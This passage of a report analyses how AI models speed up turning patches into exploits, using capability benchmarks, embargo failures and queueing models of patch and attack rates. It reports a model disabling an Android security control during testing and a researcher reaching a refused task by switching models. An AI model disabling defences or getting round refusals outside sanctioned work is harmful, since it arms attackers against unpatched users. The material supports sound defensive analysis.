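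The models differed far more at exploitation than at crashing programs. On Windows, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each triggered 13 flaws, not far behind Mythos Preview, yet neither produced an exploit. Opus 4.8 came close several times but couldn't assemble a working exploit. On Firefox, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one exploit each. Opus 4.5, which could trigger only two of the Firefox flaws, produced none. Mythos Preview was also much more reliable. When Xiao and colleagues ran 50 attempts at each Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview crashed the engine every time for seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so for one each.

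Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. These results don't prove the ratings wrong, because the ratings concern exploitation and a crash is only the first step. But the study also reports one full takeover using a flaw rated "unlikely". An administrator who relied on the ratings to prioritize updates would have put the fix for that flaw near the bottom.

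### What the test left out

The JavaScript engine ran outside the browser, so the exploits did not have to escape Firefox's sandbox. The Windows flaws were all local, so an attacker must already be running code on the machine to use them, perhaps because someone opened a malicious attachment. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one step of a real campaign.

Their times are the fastest of three attempts at each flaw. An attacker can run three attempts at once, so choosing the fastest probably affects the cost more than the speed. Their conclusion that a lone operator could turn a month's patches into exploits "in a single afternoon" still goes beyond their results. By their own timings, the work would take most of a day, and more than half of the patches would yield nothing. Those failures don't help defenders much, because defenders don't know in advance which patches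 will yield an exploit, and an attacker may need only one.

Anthropic tested its own model with the safeguards turned off, and the results supported its decision to restrict access to it. It therefore matters a lot whether outsiders get similar results.

### Tests by other researchers

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, along with the patches. They left V8's defences on, including an internal sandbox that confines memory errors. Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to run code of its choice. Public models routinely caused crashes, but only GPT-5.5 ran code, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's own agent software. Anthropic ran the Claude models for this benchmark too, but Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in Anthropic's account of the work, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, that Lee and Brumley received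 all the transcripts and verified the results.

*ExploitGym* (2026), from Berkeley and other universities, made the task easier by supplying an input that triggered each flaw and switching off the defences. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. GPT-5.5 was thus a close second on this easier task, but a distant second on V8 with its defences on. Epoch AI, a research group that compares models across benchmarks, also concluded that Mythos Preview was a big jump in exploit development.

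Mythos Preview's lead was short. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at its level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. In OpenAI's own comparison, the generally available GPT-5.6 scored 73.5% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 74.2%, according to *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent.

Chinese models were further behind. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites US government tests in which GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. It also cites a British estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

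On compiled programs, even later models still caused crashes far more often than they produced exploits. In the full set of 100 tasks that Wijayadi and colleagues built from real flaws in open-source software, GPT-5.6 triggered the flaw in 88 and exploited it in 20. Anthropic's Opus 5 triggered 85 and exploited six, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 triggered 64 and exploited none.

*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) came closest to replicating Anthropic's study under realistic conditions. It used GPT-5.6 to attack the Android kernel, which Google derives from Linux. Fixes become public in Linux first and reach phones much later. The system started with 10,301 Linux flaws that had CVE numbers and filtered out those that an ordinary Android app couldn't reach or that did too little damage. It then tried to reproduce 152 of the flaws on a virtual phone and succeeded with 38. For 17 of those,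 it built an exploit that gave an ordinary app full control of the device with Android's normal defences on.

The median exploit took 14.3 hours of the agent's time and cost $321. Including screening and failed attempts, the project cost $28,770, or $1,692 per exploit, which is close to Anthropic's figure for Windows. By comparison, three 40-hour weeks of an expert's time would cost $21,000 at $175 an hour, the rate in the earlier cost example. The exploits also worked on real phones, succeeding in 12 of 14 trials on Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. As in the Windows test, the attacker first needs a way in, here an app on the victim's phone.

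The fixes took a median of 181 days to get from Linux to the Pixel phones. That median covers only eight combinations of flaw and phone. Another nine were still unpatched when the study ended.

### Ten thousand devices

The value of a fast exploit depends on how many machines are still unpatched when it is ready. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 Windows computers, which install an update at a steady rate until 90% have it on day 7, roughly the Autopatch timetable. The other 1,000 follow at a slower steady rate until day 35. The organisation then reaches 95% on day 21, which matches Autopatch's former target, according to Redmond Magazine's *Windows Autopatch Perks* (2024).

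The number of unpatched computers on day *t* is:

- 10,000 × (1 − 0.9*t*/7) up to day 7
- 1,000 × (35 − *t*)/28 from day 7 to day 35

Adding up the unpatched computers over every day after the exploit is ready gives the total exposure in device-days.

| Exploit ready after | Computers still unpatched | Exposure from then on (device-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 9,357 | 47,661 |
| 21 days | 500 | 3,500 |
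| 30 days | 179 | 446 |

When an exploit is ready in 12 hours rather than 30 days, about 52 times as many machines are still unpatched, and total exposure is about 107 times as high. These machines are not all in equal danger, since a local exploit is useless on a computer the attacker can't reach. But an intruder may need only one of the 179 late-patched machines, as the Equifax attackers needed only one forgotten application.

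The curve probably overstates how quickly defenders patch. Xiao and colleagues describe day 7 as the point when Autopatch has distributed the update to 90% of devices, and some of those still have to restart. Waiting for restarts adds around three to five days in many companies, according to Petri's *Microsoft to Enable Hotpatch Security Updates by Default in Windows Autopatch*. Updates also tend to go out in waves, so that a faulty one affects only a few computers at first. Under the older default settings in Microsoft's *Windows update policies*, the last and largest group waited nine days. MMS MOA's conference slides, *Windows Autopatch and Hotpatch*, put 90% of devices in that group. On that schedule, 9,000 of the 10,000 computers would still be unpatched on day 8.

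If an organisation with 10,000 computers installs no patches for two months, all 10,000 are still vulnerable both 12 hours and 30 days after a flaw is disclosed. An exploit that arrives at 12 hours instead of 30 days adds about a month of exposure, but the later exploit would also have worked on every machine. Faster exploitation therefore does the most damage to organisations that patch reasonably well, while those that patch badly have more to fear from attacks becoming cheaper.

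### Organisations that were not worth attacking

Murphy and Stone made this argument in August 2025 about what they call trailing-edge organisations, which have old software, few security staff and slow patching. They argue that most discussion of whether AI favours attack or defence assumes that defenders spend more as the threat grows. They cite a model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in which extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first, because each side finds flaws the other has missed. It helps defenders later, once they can find nearly all the flaws. A company that never increases its spending doesn't reach the later stage. In a British survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

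Murphy and Stone expect AI to ease the shortage of skilled attackers that used to protect these companies, by running more of each intrusion unsupervised and by letting less skilled people attempt intrusions. They also think AI will remove some of the habits and reused tools that help investigators identify attackers, so fear of arrest will deter fewer of them.

As an invented example, suppose an attack on a small manufacturer has a 10% chance of producing a $30,000 ransom. If the attack takes $10,000 worth of skilled labour, the attacker loses money on average. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attacker makes an average profit of $2,000.

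An attacker pays for an exploit once and can use it on every target, so cheaper exploits save little per victim when there are many targets. Spread over a thousand companies, a $2,000 exploit costs $2 per company, and the expert's $21,000 version costs $21. Most of the saving per victim must therefore come from AI doing the reconnaissance and the intrusion itself. Cheap exploits matter more for obscure software. With an accounting package that has 200 customers, an attacker might never recoup the cost of three weeks of expert work, but could recoup $2,000 of model time.

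A company can also be exposed through no fault of its own. When researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library in 2014, fixing the library was simple. But owners of firewalls and industrial controllers that contained OpenSSL had to wait weeks for manufacturers to rebuild and test their products. Some manufacturers had gone out of business. The hospital in the Larkspur example was in the same position.

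Murphy and Stone doubt that these organisations could catch up quickly once attacks increase. Companies tend to spend on security after a breach, and if many are breached at the same time, they will compete for the same few specialists. Equifax had known about its patching problems for years and still hadn't fixed them when attackers broke in.

The 2026 tests support the paper's prediction about exploit speed. The evidence for the predicted surge in attacks on companies with weak security is weaker, consisting mainly of surveys, a handful of past breaches and reasoning about attackers' incentives. Confirming that prediction would require records of real attacks.

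### Can defenders close the gap?

Attackers' speed matters less if updates arrive faster, and some already do. Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Microsoft has expanded hotpatching, which fixes a running Windows computer without a restart. Tulip (2026) announced in *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default* that Autopatch would turn on hotpatching for all eligible devices from May 2026, and that this could help organisations get 90% of their devices patched in half the time.

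In the 10,000-computer example, this would mean patching 90% of the computers within three and a half days. If the last 1,000 still take another 28 days, total exposure to the 12-hour exploit falls by 40%, to 28,571 device-days. However, 8,714 computers are still unpatched when the exploit is ready. The slowest tenth of the fleet now accounts for about 60% of the exposure.

Hotpatching also doesn't cover every update. The June 2026 update required a restart, according to Microsoft's *Hotpatch-enabled devices will restart after installing the June 2026 Windows update*, with the next restart-free update due in August. Microsoft (2026) then announced that the September update would also require a restart, because it changed some components that could not be updated without one.

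Mitigations are in place before anyone discloses the flaw. Wijayadi and colleagues took the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited and rebuilt them with standard protections, such as a hidden value that reveals when something has overwritten the program's stack. The model could still trigger 15 of the flaws but exploited only two. Some of the drop may be due to chance, since the agent's attempts vary from run to run. Even so, a compiler setting stopped most of the attacks without anyone patching the specific flaws.

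Stronger models can get through more of these defences. Mythos Preview did so in V8, and GPT-5.6 did so on Android. In one Android case, GPT-5.6 first switched off a security control, then used the debugging tools this made available to find the rest of what it needed. Mitigations probably slow attackers down and make exploitation harder, but patching is still necessary.

Xiao and colleagues think reducing the number of flaws is a more durable solution, partly by moving critical code to memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent most errors of the kind in Larkspur. But where software is already in use, the rewritten version still has to be installed as an update, and a hospital that takes 17 months to install a small fix is unlikely to install a new image library any sooner.

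Manufacturers cause some of the delay, and AI could help them shorten it. Where Google patched its dated Android kernel branches, the Linux fixes reached those branches in a median of 21.5 days, compared with 181 days for Pixel phones. Shehada and Qian suspect that Google often didn't know which fixes were urgent, since only three of the 17 flaws they exploited had appeared in Android's security bulletins. For three of the others, Google shipped four or five firmware releases without a fix that was already available for the phone's kernel. The researchers suggest that Google and other manufacturers run the same kind of pipeline, so that when it produces a working exploit, they can include the fix in the next release.

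## The case that defensive discovery also arms attackers

When defenders discover a flaw in software that people already run, attackers usually exploit it after the fix is published. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Adam Kues of the security company Assetnote used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a flaw in WordPress, which runs about 40% of websites. The flaw, nicknamed wp2shell, let a stranger run commands on a site without logging in. Assetnote's team was trying to find such serious flaws before attackers did. WordPress released a fix, but attackers also used the flaw. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* describes purpose-built attack tools whose web requests carried the name "wp2shell", so their makers were presumably working from the disclosure rather than their own discovery.

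The general argument runs as follows:

1. A defender finds a flaw in software already in use, and the maintainer fixes it.
2. Outsiders can study the fix.
3. With a strong model, an attacker may be able to turn the fix into an exploit within hours.
4. Anyone who does this can attack every machine without the update. Before the fix, only someone who had found the flaw independently could do so.

If this is right, AI discovery can't benefit defenders alone, because every flaw they fix adds to the supply of n-days. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, and attackers could study each fix. The argument doesn't apply to flaws that developers catch before the code ships, or to a web service that runs only on its owner's servers, where one update protects every user.

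Attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw from its announcement alone. On 8 April 2026 the developers of marimo, an open-source programming notebook, disclosed a critical flaw. The security firm Sysdig saw the first attack 9 hours and 41 minutes later, although nobody had published a proof of concept. That speed doesn't show that the attacker used AI, because the flaw gave full command-line access through a single connection with no password, and a competent person could probably have exploited it in an evening.

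### When a fix raises total harm

Whether a fix helps overall depends on how many machines get it late and how much likelier an attack becomes once it is public. Suppose 10,000 machines run a program. For each flaw, there is some chance that attackers build an exploit within a year and hit every vulnerable machine. Suppose also that machines patched on time are safe, and that the late ones are still open when the exploit is ready. A fix then lowers the expected number of machines hit if:

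share patched late × chance of attack with a published fix < chance of attack without one

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Flaws fixed | Machines patched late | Chance of attack per flaw, no fix published | Chance of attack per flaw, fix published | Expected machines hit if nobody fixes | Expected machines hit after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 20% | 200 | 100 |
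| 1 | 30% | 2% | 20% | 200 | 600 |
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 60% | 200 | 300 |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 60% | 1,000 | 300 |
| 10 | 30% | 2% | 20% | 1,829 | 2,678 |

In the top row, the fix halves the expected harm, but it would triple it if 30% of machines were patched late. The fix would also do more harm than good if faster patch analysis raised the chance of attack from 20% to 60%. But if AI also raised attackers' chance of finding the flaw themselves to 10%, fixing it would clearly be better than leaving it alone.

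Fixing ten flaws in one update raises the expected number of machines hit by 46% when 30% of them update late, rather than tripling it as the single-flaw rows suggest. Late machines are already likely to be hit by one of the ten exploits, so the other nine add little.

The table covers only one year, which makes leaving a flaw alone look safer than it is. The Larkspur flaw went unnoticed for almost nine years. At 2% a year, the chance that attackers find and use a flaw within nine years is about 17%, which gives an expected 1,663 compromised machines. Fixing the flaw gives only 600, even if 30% of machines update late, provided they all do so within the first year. Over a long enough period, fixing a flaw therefore usually leads to fewer compromised machines, unless many never get the update.

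A fix can reduce the total number of machines hit and still leave some owners worse off. In the top row, 500 machines install the fix late, and its release raises their risk from 2% to 20%, so the expected number hit among them rises from 10 to 100. Among the other 9,500 machines, the expected number falls from 190 to zero. Most Firefox users benefit, but the hospital with the scanner is worse off.

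### Finding a flaw from a rumour

The model assumes that attackers learn nothing until the fix is released. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, described a case in which they appeared to learn earlier. Developers of an OCaml project had shared a security patch for discussion. Discussion normally takes a few days, and Madhavapeddy considers a release within a week or two reasonable. About ten minutes after the patch appeared, a website was receiving requests that tried to trick the server into handing over files outside its public folder. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were monitoring public repositories.

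Madhavapeddy then found that AI agents could locate the flaw from only a rough idea of what it involved. When Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who summarised the account, agreed with Madhavapeddy that discovery this fast looks incompatible with open-source embargoes, under which the few people who know of a flaw keep quiet until a fix is ready. Willison called for new processes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoted both men and added one sentence of his own, saying that a "mere rumor" of an exploit is enough for an AI agent to find it.

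The evidence for this is thin. Scanners send file-stealing requests to public websites all the time, so the ten-minute interval could be a coincidence, though the timing is suspicious. Madhavapeddy also knew the hint was true and could judge the agents' answers as an expert on the code. An outsider chasing rumours would waste effort on false ones. A better test would be to run the same agents on the same code with and without the hint. Wijayadi and colleagues made that kind of comparison for patches, but a patch contains far more information than a rumour.

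Still, even a modest effect would matter for embargoes. Maintainers often have to discuss a fix with the people who will review, package or install it, and any of them might accidentally reveal which component has the problem.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

An embargo on two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers, failed publicly in October 2026. The flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a server. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) notes that sites built on WordPress, Drupal and Joomla all depend on PHP. The Hacker News credits researchers at Wiz, Calif and OpenAI with finding the flaws, and EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) reports that researchers used AI tools.

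Several companies recorded attacks on their honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attackers. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) covers Amazon's findings. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) give exact times from their own honeypots.

| October 2026 (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12th, 21:03 | PHP's maintainers reserve two CVE numbers | GreyNoise |
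| 17th | Amazon records an exploit attempt | Greig |
| 20th | Details leak, two days before the planned disclosure | The Hacker News |
| 20th, 21:57 | A request shaped like an exploit reaches OffSeq's decoys | OffSeq |
| 21st, about 14:00 | PHP publishes the flaws and releases fixed versions | The Hacker News |
| 28th, 05:14 | An attacker runs commands on a GreyNoise decoy, its first confirmed success | GreyNoise |

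The attempt on 17 October came four days before the fix and three days before the reported leak, so that leak can't explain it. Someone may have found the flaws independently, or someone who already knew about them may have told others, since the maintainers had reserved the CVE numbers five days earlier. The attempt may also not have been a working attack. According to EconoTimes, Amazon could not determine whether it would succeed against real systems. OffSeq's decoys only imitate vulnerable servers, so they too can record an attempt without showing that it would have worked.

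Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the start of mass exploitation attempts to shortly after the release of the fix. By then attackers had both the leaked details and the fix, so it is hard to say which helped them more.

Most of the early attacks probably failed. On 23 October, dozens of experts told Greig that no attempt had succeeded. The public proof-of-concept code mostly worked only under laboratory conditions, and attackers were struggling with address space layout randomisation, a defence that places a program's memory at unpredictable addresses. But the security firm VulnCheck had already found a way around it and warned that others could too. By 28 October, GreyNoise had counted more than 209,000 exploitation attempts and two confirmed successes, both from one address. That day, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin,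 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had used PHP2Shell against targets in four countries, with 24 firewalls compromised.

The time to exploit is minus 4 days if measured to Amazon's first recorded attempt, but about plus 7 days if measured to GreyNoise's first confirmed success. By the second measure, the embargo's failure harmed defenders less than the headlines implied, because they still had about a week to install the fix.

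Few operators installed the fix on the first day of that week. Greig cites the scanning company Censys, which on 22 October counted more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services on affected versions and about one million on fixed ones. Someone had also built a scanner that identifies vulnerable servers remotely, so attackers could list targets before they had a working exploit.

### Flaws that attackers already hold

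Defenders can reply that leaving a flaw unfixed is still risky, because an attacker may already be using it. In November 2025, AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* described an advanced attacker using previously undisclosed flaws in both companies' products, which control who may log in to corporate networks. Fixing flaws like these takes away a method the attacker already has, and owners benefit as soon as they install the fix.

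The disclosure of a flaw in cPanel, software for managing web hosting, helped both defenders and attackers. One timestamp in the attack records that rfxn examined, if genuine, shows an attacker using the flaw about four months before its public disclosure. cPanel privately told hosting providers about the flaw on 28 April 2026, with a patch available. About 27 hours later, the CVE entry was public and the security firm watchTowr had published a working proof of concept. Any provider whose servers the early attacker had targeted badly needed the patch. But the disclosure also revealed the flaw to everyone else, and providers had little more than a day to install the patch before the mass attacks.

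Attackers with a secret flaw often use it sparingly, because each use risks exposing it. Once the flaw is public, they have no reason to hold back, and criminals running botnets (networks of hijacked machines) can exploit it too, as some tried to do with PHP. Publishing a fix might therefore endanger many ordinary targets when the secret flaw had threatened only a few valuable ones. The reply that attackers would find these flaws anyway is strongest for software that skilled attackers already search heavily. It is weaker for an obscure flaw that nobody else would have found for years, so its strength depends on how often separate searchers find the same flaws.

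AI search may also change what attackers do with the flaws they keep. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, written for the firm Margin Research, Claudia d'Antoine (2026) coined the term "half-day" for an exploit that is technically a zero-day but targets software that AI models are searching intensively. Anyone holding such an exploit has to assume that it will not stay secret for long.

A secret exploit is valuable because its seller and buyer believe only they know about it. Buyers generally can't inspect an exploit before paying, and when AI is searching heavily for flaws, they also can't be sure a rival doesn't have the same one. d'Antoine expects the market to swing quickly between too many exploits and too few. As a rough illustration, if the chance that someone finds and fixes a flaw is 2% each month, an exploit for it lasts 50 months on average. At 10%, it lasts 10 months, and a buyer who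 earns the same from it each month should pay about a fifth as much.

Defensive search can thus reduce the value of attackers' stock of secret flaws without finding all of them. But an owner who expects an exploit to expire soon has more reason to use it now instead of saving it for an important target. d'Antoine also notes that an exploit keeps some value after disclosure wherever the target never gets a patch. Since AI developers have most reason to test their models on popular software, sellers may move towards obscure products, where secrets last longer. This prediction comes from inside the trade, and testing it would require data on prices or on the age of captured exploits.

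### Hiding the fix

Maintainers could try to keep attackers from learning from fixes. They can leave security wording out of a code change, or bundle the repair with hundreds of ordinary changes. Ressler and Silvanovich both doubted that disguises fool attackers for long, and models make it cheaper to sort through changes to find the one that matters. Shehada and Qian's system sorted through thousands of Linux flaws cheaply, but those flaws all had CVE numbers, which made its task easier than that of an attacker facing silent fixes.

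Another Linux case shows how a quiet fix can fail. After a flaw called Copy Fail became public, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim saw that the fixes were insufficient and wrote another patch, which he shared the same day. As is usual for Linux networking code, the patch was public, but Kim explained its security impact only to a closed list of engineers. An outsider noticed the change, worked out its purpose and published the explanation, which ended the embargo.

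Keeping the code private until release is more effective because it removes the period when attackers can read a fix that users can't yet install. According to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy proposed combining private development with continuous releases. This still leaves a gap between the release and when users install it, and it relies on everyone involved keeping quiet, which failed for PHP.

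Secrecy also hides the urgency from the people who have to install the update, so it probably helps only when the update installs itself soon after release. Delays in the CVE system can unintentionally hide the urgency too. According to Willison, Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, reported that CVE numbers used to arrive in two or three days but now took three to four weeks. Craig-Wood therefore publishes security releases with the number still pending. An attacker can read the changed code immediately, while an administrator who waits for a CVE entry may not know there is anything to install.

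### Delivering fixes automatically

Automatic updates are the best answer to this argument because they reduce the share of machines that install fixes late. In the table, a late machine has a 20% chance of being attacked after a fix is released, compared with 2% if there is no fix, so releasing the fix lowers total harm as long as fewer than 10% of machines are late. If the chance of attack after a fix is 60%, that limit falls to about 3%.

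But an update is "late" if it installs after an exploit is ready, and models now make exploits ready much sooner. In the earlier Windows example, nearly all the computers were still unpatched when the 12-hour exploit was ready. Automatic delivery still helps a great deal there, since an attacker also needs time to reach each machine, but it can make the exposure negligible only if updates install within hours.

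Owners of machines that can't be updated that fast can put a filter in front of the software to block requests that look like the attack. Madhavapeddy's proposals included this technique, called virtual patching. According to rfxn, the first filter rules appeared about three hours after cPanel's private notice, roughly a day before the public proof of concept. But a filter rule can give attackers a hint about the flaw. The filter also checks only traffic that passes through it, so it would do little for the hospital scanner if the malicious image arrived on a disc.

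## What the race depends on: discovery, patching and attack rates

People who disagree about whether AI discovery favours attackers or defenders mostly agree on how flaws get found, fixed and exploited, but not on how fast each step happens. Writing these steps as rates makes it easier to see which speeds matter most.

### When both sides search harder

The model that Murphy and Stone cite comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). In that model, extra effort by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

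In this model, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The attacker's zero-days are the flaws that it found and the defender missed:

expected zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

For a program with 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker holds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 |
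| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 |

If both sides go from finding 10 flaws to finding 20, the attacker gains seven zero-days, but if both go from 50 to 100, the attacker loses all 25 of its zero-days. When each side finds only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the defender's work hardly affects the attacker. Once the defender has found nearly all the flaws, the attacker has almost none left to use.

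Better AI tools have the same effect as more effort by both attackers and defenders, so either side could gain the advantage. Nobody knows how many flaws Firefox contains, so we can't tell which row of the table applies to it.

Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, predict a similar sequence for a different reason. They expect the defence to win "eventually, probably", but think there may first be a few years of constant hacks because cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems won't all get patches in time. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis, by contrast, attackers gain early even if defenders fix every flaw the moment they find it.

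The model has a single round, so it doesn't count the five months an attacker might spend using a flaw before the defender finds it. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth. They also assumed that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, and more overlap would help defenders. They assumed too that both sides keep investing, which Murphy and Stone doubt for companies with weak security. If the defender keeps finding 10 flaws while the attacker goes from finding 10 to finding 100, the attacker's zero-days rise from 9 to 90.

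### New flaws and limited repair capacity

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assumed that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but they recognised that defenders can win decisively in the long run only if they find most flaws faster than developers introduce new ones. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models software in which new code keeps adding hidden flaws. In this model, defenders can eliminate all hidden flaws only if new ones stop being added.

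Suppose developers add 10 flaws a month and defenders find 5% of the hidden flaws each month. The number of hidden flaws settles at 200, because 5% of 200 is 10. If AI then makes the search four times as fast, defenders at first find 40 flaws a month, and the number of hidden flaws gradually falls to 50 and stays there. By then defenders are finding 10 a month again, even though there are three quarters fewer hidden flaws than before.

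The surge can still overwhelm the people making repairs. If they can fix 15 flaws a month, which was more than enough before the surge, the backlog peaks at about 80 after nine months and takes about two and a half years to clear. Mozilla avoided such a backlog during its own surge by assigning more people to repairs. Faghani adds that an overloaded team also gets worse at choosing what to fix first, so dangerous flaws wait behind minor ones.

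### A queue with attackers in it

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, combine the repair queue with a growing population of attackers. Their model has six rates, which can be read as events per month:

- Developers create flaws at rate γ.
- Defenders find each flaw at rate δd and add it to a repair queue. A rate of 1.5 means they take 1/1.5 of a month, or 20 days, on average.
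- Defenders patch the flaws in the queue one at a time, at rate μ.
- Attackers discover each flaw on their own at rate λ0.
- Each attacker using a flaw draws in others at rate λ, perhaps by sharing an exploit.
- Each attacker exploits the flaw once and then leaves, at rate θ.

The number of attackers on a flaw therefore tends to grow at rate λ − θ. New flaws keep joining the queue, so the effective speed of patching is μ − γ. If γ is at least μ, the queue never stops growing.

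Cosandal and colleagues calculate how many exploits an average flaw suffers before its patch is complete. The number is finite only if δd and μ − γ are both larger than λ − θ. In that case, writing κ for λ − θ:

expected exploits = (θλ0 ÷ κ) × [(*g* − 1) ÷ κ − 1 ÷ (μ − γ) − 1 ÷ δd]

where *g* = δd(μ − γ) ÷ [(μ − γ − κ)(δd − κ)]

If λ = 2, θ = 1, δd = 1.5, μ = 4, γ = 1 and λ0 = 0.1, then κ is 1, μ − γ is 3, and *g* is 4.5 ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 4.5. The expected number of exploits is 0.1 × (3.5 − 0.33 − 0.67) = 0.25, or one for every four flaws.

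Now suppose AI doubles the speed of both sides. The answer depends on what exactly doubles:

| Change | λ − θ | δd | μ − γ | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Double λ, λ0, δd and μ | 3 | 3 | 7 | Unbounded |
| Double θ as well | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0.22 |
| Double γ as well (every rate) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.25 |

In the second row, discovery is twice as fast, but the attackers' growth rate has tripled and caught up with the discovery rate, which makes the average infinite.

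Each flaw suffers a finite number of exploits, but the average is infinite because a few flaws stay unfound for a very long time while the number of attackers exploiting them grows very fast. The typical flaw becomes safer. At the starting point, a flaw with the median lifespan lasts 25 days and suffers 0.045 exploits on average. After the doubling in the second row, it lasts 12 days and suffers 0.023. Real attackers would run out of machines to attack, so "unbounded" is best read as a warning that the longest-lived flaws cause most of the damage.

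### Why the doubling fails

Cosandal and colleagues conclude that equal improvements by attackers and defenders need not preserve security. In their example, γ = 0.8, μ = 1, δd = 0.25, λ = 0.4, θ = 0.25 and λ0 = 0.4 give 34 exploits per flaw. Doubling the attackers' two arrival rates and the defenders' two rates makes that number unbounded.

This result depends on holding θ fixed. The difference between λ and θ is what matters, and doubling only λ nearly quadruples it, from 0.15 to 0.55. If θ doubles too, the expected number of exploits falls from 34 to about 6.6. If every rate doubles, it returns to 34, because speeding up everything equally changes only how quickly events happen.

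Cosandal and colleagues fixed θ and γ to isolate the effect of the other rates. This is reasonable for a demonstration but doubtful as a forecast about AI, because θ is also the speed at which attackers carry out exploits, and AI would presumably raise that. On the other hand, a real attacker with an automated tool doesn't leave after one victim. If each attacker hit 50 machines before moving on, the starting example would have 12.5 exploits per flaw instead of 0.25, but the condition for a finite average would not change.

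The effect of doubling also depends on the starting values of δd and μ. Cosandal and colleagues prove that if defenders have a fixed total to divide between discovery (δd) and patching (μ), they do best when δd = μ − γ. In the worked example, moving from δd = 1.5 and μ = 4 to δd = 2.25 and μ = 3.25 cuts the expected exploits from 0.25 to 0.14. The same doubling that was so harmful before (with θ and γ fixed) now lowers them further, to 0.10. This assumes that a unit of discovery costs the same as a unit of patching, which is unlikely now that AI has made discovery so cheap.

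The infinite average also requires attackers to keep attracting others forever. In a second version of the model, interest fades after the first attacker finds the flaw, and the expected number of exploits is always finite. With λ = 2, θ = 1 and interest fading at rate 1 per month, the first attacker sets off about 3.2 exploits in total, even if nobody patches the flaw. For most flaws, fading interest seems more realistic than endless growth, though old flaws in unpatched equipment can stay useful to attackers for years.

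Speeding up everything can raise the risk per month even when it leaves the risk per flaw unchanged. In the last row of the table, flaws arrive twice as often, so there are twice as many exploits each month. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) made this point with an earlier model in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, where speeding up every rate fourfold raised successful exploits from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. Their totals don't quite add up, since 5 flaws arrive and defenders can patch at most 2.5, which leaves attackers at least 2.5 in the long run, more than the 2.06 reported. The fourfold increase doesn't depend on that discrepancy. The same effect would occur if AI led developers to write more code with as many flaws per line as before.

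### Adding installation

Cosandal and colleagues end a flaw's life when its patch is complete. For the hospital scanner, that would mean 17 months too early.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, separate writing a patch from installing it. Their model covers flaws disclosed before a patch exists and uses data from before AI could do much of this work. In this model, the share of systems that attackers can exploit peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. Writing patches instantly barely helps, because most of the delay is in installation. It takes about 100 days for half the systems to install a patch. Writing exploits instantly makes every unpatched system exploitable from the first day.

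They found that installing patches five times as fast would help more than writing them instantly. If the patch and the exploit are both ready on day 0, 68% of systems are still exposed on day 55 at the old installation speed, but only 15% at five times that speed.

The queue model can include installation as a third stage, in which each machine installs the finished patch at rate ρ. The expected number of exploits is then finite only if ρ is also larger than λ − θ, meaning that the number of unpatched machines halves faster than the number of attackers doubles. In the worked example, the expected number of exploits per flaw rises from 0.25 to 0.65 with ρ = 2, an average installation time of 15 days, and becomes infinite with ρ = 1.

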